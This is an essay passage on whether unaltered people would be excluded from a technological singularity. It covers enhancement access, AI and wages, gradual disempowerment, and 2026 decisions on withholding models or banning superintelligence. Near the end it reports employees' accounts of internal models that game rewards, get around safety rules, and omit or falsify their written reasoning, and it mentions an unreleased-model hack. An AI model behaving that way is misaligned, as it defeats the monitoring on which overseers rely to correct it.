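Kurzweil's argument assumes that technology determines the delay, but the people who own an invention can change it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* by Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) gives the example of the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London. In the early 1600s, they developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and they kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device he had invented independently,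 and within a decade forceps became part of standard practice.

The other example is the three-point seat belt, which Nils Bohlin invented at Volvo in 1959. Volvo filed an open patent, so other carmakers could use the design without paying. The belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

Early users of an enhancement could lengthen the delay by keeping it secret, as the Chamberlens did, or by lobbying for longer patents. In the 2005 chapter, Kurzweil predicted that supporters of enhancement would win any public debate about it because people with enhanced intelligence "will be far better debaters". Early users could use the same skill to lobby against sharing the enhancement.

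Suppose the delay starts at two years and early users lengthen it by six months every year. After 20 years the delay is 12 years, and early users are 4,096 times ahead instead of four. If they lengthened it by a full year every year, everyone else would stop improving.

### What depends on other people

Late access does more harm with some goods than with others. If a treatment adds ten healthy years to a woman's life, it is worth as much to her in 2045 whether or not her neighbor got it in 2035. The delay harms her only if she dies or falls ill while she waits, but that harm can be terrible. Kurzweil himself called it tragic that rich countries had been slow to share AIDS drugs with poor ones, and that millions died as a result.

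Economists call a place at a leading university a positional good, because its value depends on where a person stands compared with others. If every applicant gains 20 IQ points, the same people get in as before. Bargaining power is also positional. A worker who becomes twice as productive may still have to accept lower pay if her rivals become ten times as productive.

Other goods become more valuable as more people have them. A phone, for example, is useless for calling people if nobody else has one. In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2009), Buchanan, Cole and Keohane describe literacy as a cognitive enhancement, and it is clearly more useful when other people can read. They also note that some drugs help less intelligent people most. If everyone took such a drug, it would narrow the gap.

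Buchanan and colleagues are more worried about exclusion. They imagine that most people become "enhanced cooperators", who work together in new and extremely productive ways that others can't follow. The rest would be no less able than before, but they could no longer take part in the main work of their society and would in effect be "the newly disabled". American law requires public buildings to make reasonable accommodation for people in wheelchairs, and Buchanan and colleagues think unenhanced people could have a similar claim.

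Meeting that claim might hold enhanced people back. A ramp doesn't slow down the people who take the stairs, but if a thousand enhanced engineers had to wait while an unenhanced colleague followed each step, they would lose most of what they had gained from enhancement.

In *Transhumanism*, political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) argued that equality might be the first victim of enhancement. He wrote that liberal societies give everyone the same rights because they believe all people share a human essence that matters more than their differences. Transhumanists want to change that essence, and Fukuyama asked what rights the enhanced would claim over "those left behind". He thought the threat was greater for people in the poorest countries.

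The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in an essay also titled *Transhumanism* (Bostrom, 2004). He argued that democracies have never assumed that people have equal abilities, only that they are equal under the law, and that enhanced people could be too. He agreed that societies would have to guard against discrimination for or against enhanced people, and he wanted enhancement to be as widely available and affordable as possible.

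Bostrom is right that differences in ability don't justify unequal rights, but people with the same rights can still have unequal influence. An enhanced citizen would have one vote, the same as an unaltered one, but might be able to persuade a million other voters.

### How well the phone comparison holds

Kurzweil is right that mobile networks have spread far. More than 96 percent of people live within range of mobile broadband, according to *Facts and Figures* (2025), a yearly report by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. Far fewer use the internet. Odendaal (2026), in *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains*, reports that about 6 billion people, or 74 percent, were online in 2025 and 2.2 billion were not. CADE's *Global internet use reaches 6 Billion* also has figures on 5G, the newest widely available kind of mobile network.

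| Share of people in 2025 | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Using the internet | 94% | 23% |
| Covered by 5G | 84% | 4% |

Twenty-six percent of people are offline, but fewer than 4 percent live out of range of a signal, so more than four in five of those offline could already get one. CADE lists affordability and skills among the remaining obstacles. The number of people offline fell by about 100 million in a year. At that rate, everyone would be online around 2047, two years after Kurzweil expects the singularity.

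His forecast that the delay would fall to two or three years by 2025 looks wrong for mobile networks. Operators began selling 5G in 2019, and six years later it covered almost nobody in low-income countries. According to the ITU, many of these countries still rely mainly on 3G, which dates from 2001.

Joseph Ting, a public health researcher in Australia, warned Kurzweil that enhancement might not reach everyone in an exchange of letters, *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014). Kurzweil pointed to the world's six billion mobile phones. Ting replied that a basic phone on a slow network is much worse than the latest iPhone, and that a similar gap in quality would persist in enhancements.

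A $1,000 phone isn't 33 times as useful as a $30 one, because both can make the same call and find the same article. If extra intelligence also stopped being useful beyond some point, late users who reached that point would lose little by being far behind. But Kurzweil expects people to want a millionfold increase in intelligence. If all of that increase is worth having, the comparison with phones is misleading, because being a thousand times behind would be a serious loss.

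AI assistants are the enhancement that best fits his price argument, because they are software and require no surgery. But people have to be online to use the leading assistants, which limited direct use in low-income countries to at most 23 percent of people in 2025, even where the assistant was free.

The argument fits implants much less well. Suppose an implant costs $100,000, half of it for the device and half for the operation. If the price of the device halves every year, it falls to $49 after ten years, but if the surgeon, nurses and hospital charge the same as before, the total is still just over $50,000. Patients may also need checkups, repairs and a replacement every few years. Surgical robots could lower these costs, but there is no reason to expect the costs to halve every year.

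Buyers may not see the savings even where the underlying technology gets cheaper. In 2016, Branwen estimated that scoring five embryos cost about $2,500. If that cost had halved every year, it would have fallen below $3 by 2026. The embryo audit in Komando's title costs $25,000, though it may include much more than Branwen's estimate did.

Kurzweil considers drugs an information technology as well. He wrote in 2005 that the price of AIDS drugs had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars per patient a year to about $100 in poor countries. But technology was not the only cause. Buchanan and colleagues list AIDS drugs among the medicines that companies donated or sold at reduced prices under agreements with governments.

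Insurance may not cover enhancement. *Transcranial Electrical Stimulation to Enhance Cognitive Performance of Healthy Minors* predicts that insurers will refuse to pay for devices that pass a weak current through the skull, because they don't treat an illness. Wealthier people may also be more likely to hear about the devices. But the effect on inequality also depends on how well an enhancement works, as *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* points out about drugs. Today's stimulants, which mostly affect alertness and effort, could hardly create an elite.

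### Who would want it and who would refuse

People who develop brain technology have mixed feelings about selling it as an enhancement. *Researchers’ Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement* reports the views of scientists who work on implants that adjust their electrical current to a patient's brain activity. Thirty-five percent raised concerns about social and economic effects, especially wider inequality, while 26 percent had partly positive views. One researcher predicted that enhancement would be "very costly, and probably not coverable by insurance". Others feared that if it became common, people would need it to compete.

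These scientists know the technology well, but they are not typical of the people who would have to decide whether to use it. The surveys of Americans that Ishii cites are closer to public opinion, and in them about half accepted choosing embryos for intelligence. But people who accept that other parents may do this may not want to do it themselves.

Kurzweil doesn't expect refusals to last. People say they don't want their brains connected to computers, he said in the interview that PC Gamer quotes, but "they thought they didn’t want phones either!" He may be right, but perhaps only because of the competitive pressure that Phoenix described. Fukuyama asked whether anyone could risk not following once some people moved ahead. People would lose more by refusing some enhancements than others. Someone who refuses an implant that all their colleagues have may lose their job as well as the implant's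 benefits, whereas someone who refuses a life-extending treatment loses only the extra years.

Bostrom thinks individuals should generally decide for themselves whether to be enhanced. To make that a real choice, a government might have to protect people who refuse, for instance by forbidding employers to require an implant. But employers could still promote whoever did the best work, and if that was usually someone with an implant, the law would do little to protect those who refused.

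### Policies to widen access

The most direct remedy is for governments to pay. Fukuyama expected that if only the rich could afford genetic enhancement, political pressure would eventually force democratic governments to respond, according to a review of his book *Our Posthuman Future* in The American Prospect. At $1,000 each, enhancing all 8.3 billion people would cost $8.3 trillion. Governments could cut that to about $1 trillion by choosing versions three years older, but recipients would then be behind by another factor of eight.

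Political pressure also works mainly within countries, and few of the world's poorest people can vote in the countries rich enough to pay for their enhancement. One person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, and at $3 a day, $1,000 is eleven months' income.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They base this partly on the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to share in scientific advances and their benefits. They suggest delivering those benefits by publishing research, releasing AI models openly, offering services for free and having governments provide them.

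But they acknowledge that the argument from human rights weakens once people's basic needs are met. It therefore supports a right to medicine much better than a right to superhuman memory. This could change if most people were enhanced. When nearly everyone can read, a person who can't read needs help to live a normal life, and the same might become true of people without enhancement.

Buchanan and colleagues propose a new international body, the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, to deal with inventions that spread too slowly because their owners charge monopoly prices. It would work in stages:

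1. The institute puts the invention on a watchlist and privately notifies the owner.
2. If access does not improve, it issues a public warning.
3. If that fails, its assembly votes on whether to authorize compulsory licenses, which let other firms make the product without the owner's permission.
4. The owner gets a last chance to change its policy before a country issues the licenses.

The licenses would apply only in certain countries and last between one and ten years. The institute would pay the owner a fair price, somewhere between nothing and full monopoly profits. Rich countries, poor countries, charities and innovative firms might each have eight of the 32 seats in the assembly. Immediate action would require a large majority overall and a majority in three of the four groups, so poor countries and charities could not act without support from a third group. Buchanan and colleagues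 expect the threat of a license to be enough in most cases.

The plan suits a patented drug that is cheap to make, but is less suited to an implant whose main cost is surgery. It would also have done little about the Chamberlens' forceps, because a license doesn't reveal how a secret device works. The plan would also be slow. If ability doubled every year, the early users' lead would quadruple during two years of warnings and votes.

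Governments could instead limit enhancement itself, so that nobody gets too far ahead. Buchanan and colleagues doubt that bans would work. Nobody can reliably predict whether an invention will increase or reduce injustice, and researchers can move to countries with looser rules, as some did with gene therapy and embryonic stem cells. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* adds that a ban could preserve existing injustices that enhancement might correct.

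A worldwide limit would make most sense for positional goods. If no student could take a memory drug before a university entrance exam, the same students would get in as if they had all taken it, and none would face the side effects. But banning the drug for people with dementia would be cruel. A regulator who wanted to allow only the medical use would have to check who was taking the drug and why, as sports authorities do when an athlete needs a banned medicine for an illness.

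## What unaltered people would receive

Suppose most people never join the singularity, whether because of the price, the law or their own wishes. They could still receive part of what it produces, through any of five channels:

- wages, if somebody still wants to pay for their work
- income from shares, land or other capital that they own
- public transfers, if a government taxes the winners
- cheaper goods and better medicine
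- the goodwill of whoever is in control

### A hundredfold economy

In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units of goods a year, half of the income goes to workers and half to the owners of capital. Output then rises a hundredfold, while labor's share falls to 1 percent.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times |
| Total wages | 50 | 100 | 2 times |
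| Owners' income | 50 | 9,900 | 198 times |

If the number of workers and the prices they pay stay the same, each worker can buy twice as much as before. But the owners, whose total income used to equal the workers', now receive 99 times as much as the workers. If both groups spent the same percentage of their income on lobbying and political advertising, the workers' share of that spending would fall from a half to a hundredth.

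Rising land prices could also wipe out the workers' gain. Suppose they used to spend 15 of their 50 units on land, mostly for housing, and 35 on everything else. If land became 4.4 times as expensive, their doubled wages would no longer pay for what they bought before. Owners with 198 times their old income could easily bid the price up that far.

On the other hand, helping the workers would be cheap. A 1 percent tax on the owners would raise 99 units, enough to nearly double the workers' income again. In the old economy, doubling the workers' income would have taken everything the owners earned.

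Labor's share of American income is still far from 1 percent. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, cites a measure for American businesses outside farming in which capital's share has recently risen as high as 44 percent, leaving 56 percent for labor. Capital's share of the whole American economy is lower and has changed less. In rich countries, capital's share has historically stayed between 20 and 40 percent. These changes are small compared with the example, and AI is only one possible cause.

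### What human work would be worth

A machine can make a worker more or less valuable. An employer will pay more, for example, for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) distinguishes augmentation, in which machines let people do things they couldn't do before, from automation, in which machines do what people already did. He thinks augmentation mattered far more than automation for most of the past two centuries, and notes that median pay has risen more than tenfold since 1820.

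He worries that AI companies are too keen on automation. If the ancient Greeks had automated every job they had, he points out, they would have had all the leisure and clay pots they wanted, but their doctors would still have been bleeding patients. Most of the value created since then comes from new things, which is a good reason to build tools that help people invent. But a superintelligence could invent by itself, and teams of people and AI already tend to do worse than the better of the two alone, so augmentation protects wages only while people still have something to add.

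Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, consider what happens when they don't. In their model, output depends on capital and on labor, and a machine worker is a perfect substitute for a human one:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Here Y is output, K is capital, H is the number of human workers and M is the number of machine workers. In a simple case, output is the square root of capital times labor, so capital and labor each earn half of the income. The economy starts with 100 human workers and 100 units of buildings and equipment.

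| Stage | Output | Pay per person | Human share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Owners add 300 machine workers | 200 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| Buildings and equipment also quadruple | 400 | 0.50 | 12.5% |

Pay halves at first because four times as many workers share the same buildings. It returns to its original level once owners have built enough new ones, and the economy is then four times as large.

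The recovery can't happen if land is the scarce resource, because nobody can build more of it. Wages then keep falling as machines multiply, and landowners collect the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz reach a bleak conclusion in which machines or enhanced humans outbid unaltered people for land and energy. Losing to enhanced humans would leave unaltered people little better off than losing to machines. Their numbers could shrink even without starvation, because they might decide they can't afford the space and schooling they want for their children.

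In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is more hopeful about wages. He assumes that AI can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He separates essential work, such as producing energy and food, from work the economy can grow without, such as live entertainment. Machines eventually take on every kind of essential work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some of the other work may stay with people, because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere.

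Once a computer can do a job, the cost of the computing limits what people can earn doing it. If a computer can translate a page with $5 worth of computing power, nobody will pay a human translator more than $5. If new software needs half as much computing power, that limit falls to $2.50. But if software improves that much at everything, each unit of computing power produces twice as much and becomes twice as valuable, so the limit stays at $5. It falls only when AI improves at translation faster than at other work.

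When machines do some of every kind of work, output in Restrepo's model is

Y = A × (Q + L)

where Q is the total computing power, L is the computing power it would take to replace every human worker, and A is what each unit of computing power produces. Total wages are A × L, which stops growing, while Q continues to grow. Labor's share is L / (Q + L), so it falls to 1 percent when Q is 99 times L.

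Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers together perform about 10^21. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, the world's computing power would have to double 23 to 30 times before the labor of 8.3 billion people was worth only 1 percent of income. AI may need much less computing than a brain for the same job, in which case that point would come sooner.

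Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as in a world without computers. A town that banned AI and went on producing in the old way would earn the old wages, so in a competitive market workers as a group can't earn less than that outside it. The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real town would need land and energy, and would have to outbid data centers for both, although AI might help increase the supply. Even if total wages rise, particular workers can lose.

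In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gain much less certain. Workers already use computers, so comparing their situation with a world without computers doesn't show that they would gain from here on. When machines have taken over the most expert part of a job, wages have fallen. If the shareholders of AI companies gained overwhelming political power, workers might not even receive what their work was worth. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will keep growing so easily. The yearly improvement in processor performance fell from 52 percent around the turn of the century to 4 percent between 2015 and 2018, though companies have partly made up for this by buying far more chips.

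How workers fare during the transition depends on what is holding automation back. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually as workers move from one task to another. If software is the obstacle, a breakthrough can make it possible to automate the last task that only a certain group of workers could do. Workers who had earned a large premium for a rare skill would then see their pay suddenly fall to the cost of the computing that replaces them.

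### Cures and cheap goods

Someone with low wages could still benefit from a cure for cancer. Once a person or machine has found it, any number of people can share the knowledge without using it up. Medicine may therefore be the best reason for unaltered people to welcome a singularity they can't join.

Owners can still keep a discovery secret or patent it. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest shortening patents so that prices fall sooner, which moves some of the gain from inventors to everyone who buys the product. If patents are too short, fewer people will invent, but there should be a length at which innovation continues and workers also gain. This trade-off might matter less if AI made inventing very cheap.

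Better medicine doesn't give people more control. A pet cat gets vaccines and surgery that no cat could have invented, and may live much longer than a stray. But its owner still decides where it lives and whether it has kittens.

### Living off investments

People whose work is worth little could live on what they own. Economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a world in which uploaded human minds do nearly all the work and ordinary humans retire. Those with investments do very well, because the economy might double about every month. If a retiree's $10,000 grew at the same rate, it would become about $41 million in a year. Someone who started with nothing would need insurance or charity.

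Many people would start with no wealth. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have none or owe more than they own, and 42 percent owned no stock in 2022. The richest 1 percent hold 54 percent of the publicly traded stock that American households own, while the poorest half hold 1 percent. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, and a cheap house can't be used to make robots. The companies that grow fastest may also stay private, which would keep most small investors out.

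Trammell and Patel argue that such inequality partly corrected itself in the past. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as owners accumulated capital, each piece of it earned less and workers became more valuable. Robots that can work without people would remove that check, and whoever saved most would keep pulling ahead. Suppose two families each have $1 million and earn 20 percent a year. The first spends half of its income and the second spends a fifth. After 50 years the first has about $117 million and the second has about $1.67 billion, or 14 times as much.

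Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown by combining cheap labor with imported machines and methods, which no longer works when labor isn't needed. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to depend mostly on how much capital it had at the start.

Several critics replied to their essay. The economist Brian Albrecht questions whether labor's share will fall to zero and whether only a worldwide tax on capital could stop extreme inequality. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he complains that it is easy to lose track of the separate issues involved, which include how fast equipment wears out. That rate can make a large difference to how much owners can spend. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value each year. At that rate, the owner of a $100 chip that earns $40 a year has to set aside $30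 to replace it and can live on only $10. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that people in these debates often rely on assumptions they haven't stated or even noticed.

One such assumption is that the law will still protect what people own. The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to expect AI to do everything while property law stays the same, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that the most intelligent people have not always decided who owned what, and that humans might keep control of somewhat smarter machines by threatening to switch them off. But if the gap in intelligence grew too large, people might be as helpless as a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

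A two-year-old can own a house because other adults will take a thieving guardian to court. Hanson hoped the retirees would be protected in a similar way, since the uploaded minds would rely on property law in their dealings with one another and robbing the retirees could undermine it. This is a real reason for restraint, but it did not stop European settlers in North America, who kept strict property law among themselves while they took land from the people who already lived there.

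People might also lose their property without anyone stealing it. A critic commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay argues that AIs will understand new kinds of investment better than people do and will eventually own nearly everything. People could hire AIs to invest for them, but only if they could trust those AIs. Korinek and Stiglitz consider the danger that people will sell land too readily, because machines are more patient and can afford to pay more. They suggest forbidding such sales and giving people permanent rights to a supply of energy, which would create what they call a human "reservation". The ban would keep a family from losing its home in one bad year, but it would also prevent the family from selling the home to pay for something it wanted more.

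### When institutions no longer need people

Restrepo notes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse. Once machines can do all the essential work, he writes, "we would not be missed". People could then lose influence as well as their sense of purpose, because threatening to stop working is one of the main ways they get others to listen.

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues made this the basis of an argument they called gradual disempowerment. Companies, governments and cultures serve people today partly because they need people to function. As AI takes over the work, this reason weakens. People could end up with no influence over what happens to them even if every system did roughly what its operators wanted, without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in ability. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarizes how this might happen in the economy,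 politics and culture, then criticizes the argument.

A company has to offer decent pay to attract workers and make things people want in order to attract customers. It can ignore workers if machines do the work, and largely ignore human customers if it sells mostly to other automated companies. People would also lose their places in management, where they might have noticed a harmful decision and objected.

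A government needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and fight its wars. When soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, a ruler has to negotiate. A ruler with robot soldiers and an income from taxing data centers would not need to negotiate. Elections might continue, but politicians would probably ask AI systems what the law says and how to change it, until voters and ministers were approving decisions they had hardly influenced. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state that works very efficiently without real democratic participation.

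The effects on culture are harder to predict. Until recently, a story or an idea could survive only if people cared enough to repeat it. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, ideas can spread because they exploit human weaknesses or because other AI systems repeat them. Over time this could change what people want, including whether they want to stay in control.

Each of these losses would make the others harder to reverse. People who lost their jobs might turn to the government for help, but a government that didn't depend on their taxes would have less reason to provide it. AI-generated media might also persuade them that they had nothing to complain about.

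People might keep formal rights that give them little real power. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king can't decide how to spend the money it collects. People could likewise still legally own companies whose decisions they no longer understood or controlled.

### Whether people would let it happen

British kings fought to keep their power. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688 after defying Parliament. People who saw themselves losing power might also fight to keep it. Jedlička's main objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that they describe a society that slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. They describe many ways one loss can lead to another, but none in which a loss provokes people into reversing it.

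Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Fear of AI could similarly cause strikes, bans or political upheaval long before any machine is superintelligent. Jedlička calls this kind of break a "social singularity".

This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. But strikes and votes work best while companies and governments still depend on the people striking and voting. If people wait until machines have taken over most of the work, they may have little left to withhold.

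Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep some power even then, because they could still do damage. The critic who commented on their essay is unconvinced, because a state that runs on machines would have less to fear from threats that mainly endanger humans. If the threats did work, rulers would have a reason to want fewer people around or to control them more tightly. It would therefore be dangerous for people's right to vote to depend on their ability to cause a disaster.

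Other critics expect power to go to a few people rather than to machines or to no one. One, in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, considers this more plausible than complete human disempowerment, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates it about ten times as likely. The difference matters a great deal when deciding how to prevent the outcome, but it would matter less to unaltered people outside the ruling group, who would lose their influence either way.

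*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI with good motives might serve them better than they serve themselves. A patient who lets a good surgeon decide how to operate doesn't mind giving up that control. But she can choose another surgeon and can usually tell afterwards whether the operation worked. People who had handed every decision to AI might be unable to replace it or judge its results.

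If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, these advisers might warn people in time. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a proponent of the disempowerment argument replies that good advice may not be enough. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate peace. Or they might find cleverer ways to threaten one another, while states with weaker diplomats refused any deal for fear of being tricked. The proponent isn't certain which would happen, and thinks it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

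### Settling the shares in advance

If people's bargaining power is going to shrink, they have a strong reason to secure their share of the gains early. Brynjolfsson warns that people who rely on payments from a fully automated economy would be in a weak position if those in control later decided to pay less. Ownership may be somewhat safer than a yearly payment, because taking it away requires openly breaking the law.

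Korinek and Stiglitz mention a proposal to give workers shares in companies. If the workers in the hundredfold economy had owned even 10 percent of the capital from the start, their total income would have risen almost twentyfold, from 55 units to 1,090, instead of doubling.

A public wealth fund would extend this to people without jobs. The government would buy or receive shares on behalf of all its citizens and pay them the returns. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Restrepo similarly suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land. Trammell and Patel also mention a proposal by Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few large companies that anyone could invest in and that governments would regulate like utilities. People with no savings would still need someone to give them shares.

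AI companies could also make windfall commitments, promising now to give away part of their profits if those profits ever exceeded a huge threshold, such as 1 percent of the world's output. A company might agree because the promise costs almost nothing today, when no company earns anywhere near that much. Keeping the promise could cost trillions of dollars, and by then the company might be more powerful than any court that tried to enforce it.

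Taxes could raise far more than voluntary promises, but owners can move their capital elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new money into the other country and capital earns 5 percent a year, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in about ten years. If capital earns 100 percent, it takes one year. They therefore want countries to agree on a worldwide tax that is higher for larger fortunes, though they admit this would be very hard to achieve.

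Land can't be moved abroad to avoid a tax. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn no more than about 5 percent of world income, and conclude that taxing them would not be enough to stop inequality from growing. But 5 percent might be plenty to give unaltered people a good life. In the hundredfold economy, that share would be 500 units a year, five times unaltered people's total wages.

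Korinek and Stiglitz defend transfers against the objection that the owners earned their money. They see transfers as a substitute for insurance that nobody had the chance to buy. If people could have bought it before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, the winners would now be paying the losers under contracts they had freely signed. Korinek and Stiglitz also point out that public money paid for much of the research that led to AI.

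Most of these plans, like public money for enhancement, would stop at national borders, so people in countries without AI companies or much capital would still depend on the generosity of foreigners.

### Benign treatment

Vinge's best case for people who stay unaltered was "benign treatment" by those who had surpassed them. I. J. Good had proposed a rule that would require it, which Vinge paraphrased in 1993 as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge loved the idea but said most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is so hard to explain what anyone would gain by following it.

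Kindness often benefits the giver because the other person can return it. Unaltered people could do very little for a superintelligence, so a selfish one would need some other reason to be kind to them. It might expect to meet a still greater mind and hope to be judged by how it had treated them. But the greater mind would also need a reason to care about that, such as fear of a mind greater than itself. A mind that knew it was the greatest would have nothing to fear, so the reasoning would fail for it and then for every mind below it.

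A superintelligence might still follow the rule because it could not easily prove that no greater mind existed anywhere, and kindness to humans might take very few of its resources. Korinek and Stiglitz estimate that people use about 0.1 percent of the energy the Earth receives from the sun. A superintelligence that cared only about keeping its resources might give up that much if doing so lowered its risk of losing everything by more than 0.1 percentage points. But it would have to think that a greater mind was likely enough to be watching and to reward kindness rather than something else.

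A superintelligence could also be kind because it cared about people, whether its makers had built it to care or it had once been human. It would then need no rule to make it kind. People would be safe for as long as it went on caring, but they would have no way to make it continue.

Vinge thought that if humans could follow Good's rule, this might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is. People spend large sums on their pets and on protecting some wild species. They also kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, although many people could afford to eat something else.

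## Exclusion by decision

People who can't return a favor depend on what those in control decide, and companies and lawmakers are already making some of these decisions. A company can keep its strongest AI models to itself, a legislature can ban superintelligence, and companies and governments can slow development.

| Decision | Who bears most of the cost | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the strongest models inside a company | Outsiders who could have used them | The company, and people whom misuse would have harmed |
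| Forbid superintelligence | People whom its discoveries would have saved | Everyone it would have killed or left powerless |
| Slow development | People who die during the delay | People who would have died in a hasty launch |

### Keeping the strongest models inside

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model posed a critical cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it announced that Astra had reached the critical level. It would release the model broadly but at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

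A restriction like this gives defenders on the list a head start. If a bank's engineers can use the model to find a flaw in the bank's software, they can fix it before criminals get the same tool. Defenders who are not on the list, such as small hospitals, may get the tool on the same day as the people who want to attack them.

Anthropic used a model it called Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data but had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains. Companies ordinarily keep prototypes private, and this one was only a modest improvement.

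By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep all future frontier models internal, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Mills (2026) based this account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, on more than two dozen sources, who said the companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and hard to control in tests.

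The employees gave two technical reasons. First, in reinforcement learning, a more capable model is better at finding ways to earn rewards by cheating, including by getting around safety rules. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such behavior, but the most advanced internal models now sometimes leave their reasoning out or write a misleading version of it. One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

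Keeping a model internal protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but protects them much less from a model that nobody can control. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face hack.

An intelligence explosion would probably start inside a company, where AI helps build the next AI. If a company stopped releasing models but kept using them for research, the public would lose access while the explosion continued.

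### Who falls behind when models stay private

Suppose a company's internal model is six months ahead of the one it sells, and ability doubles every three months, as the best score on *TasteVal* has recently done. The company's researchers then work with a model four times as capable as the one its customers use. If the company extends the gap to a year, its internal model is 16 times as capable. The company could use that advantage to enter its customers' markets, or to build an even better model that it also withholds.

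Sam Altman warned in August that a few companies or people might end up controlling AI, leaving nobody else with a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI likewise says it wants to empower people broadly and that a future in which many share power is safer.

Outsiders could still benefit from a private model. Mills reports that some people want the companies to keep the most advanced intelligence to themselves and offer products built with it, for science or business, to the public. If such a model found a cure for Alzheimer's disease, a patient could benefit from the drug without access to the model. But like the people in the previous section, she would receive what others decide to make. A scientist who wanted to use the model on a disease the company had no interest in would have to persuade the company first.

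### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban anyone from building superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

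The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. He gives the bill little chance in the current Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies support it. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

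The first definition sets a much lower threshold than Chalmers and most other writers on the singularity do. The bill would cover a system that only equalled people across many tasks, so the ban would take effect long before an intelligence explosion was complete.

The ban would leave some routes to the singularity open. Biological enhancement would stay legal, because an adult with a better memory or a child from a selected embryo is not an AI system. The status of uploading is less clear, because an upload would run on a computer and match human performance by design. A court might have to decide whether a woman who had moved her mind into a machine was a person or a prohibited product. An implant that connected a brain to a very capable AI would be useless if nobody could legally build the AI.

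If the ban worked everywhere, no elite would gain superintelligence while others went without. But people who expect superintelligence to cure their illnesses would lose that chance.

### Slowing the loop

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects both a ban and a pause, and calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

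Instead, he wants a law with five parts:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models
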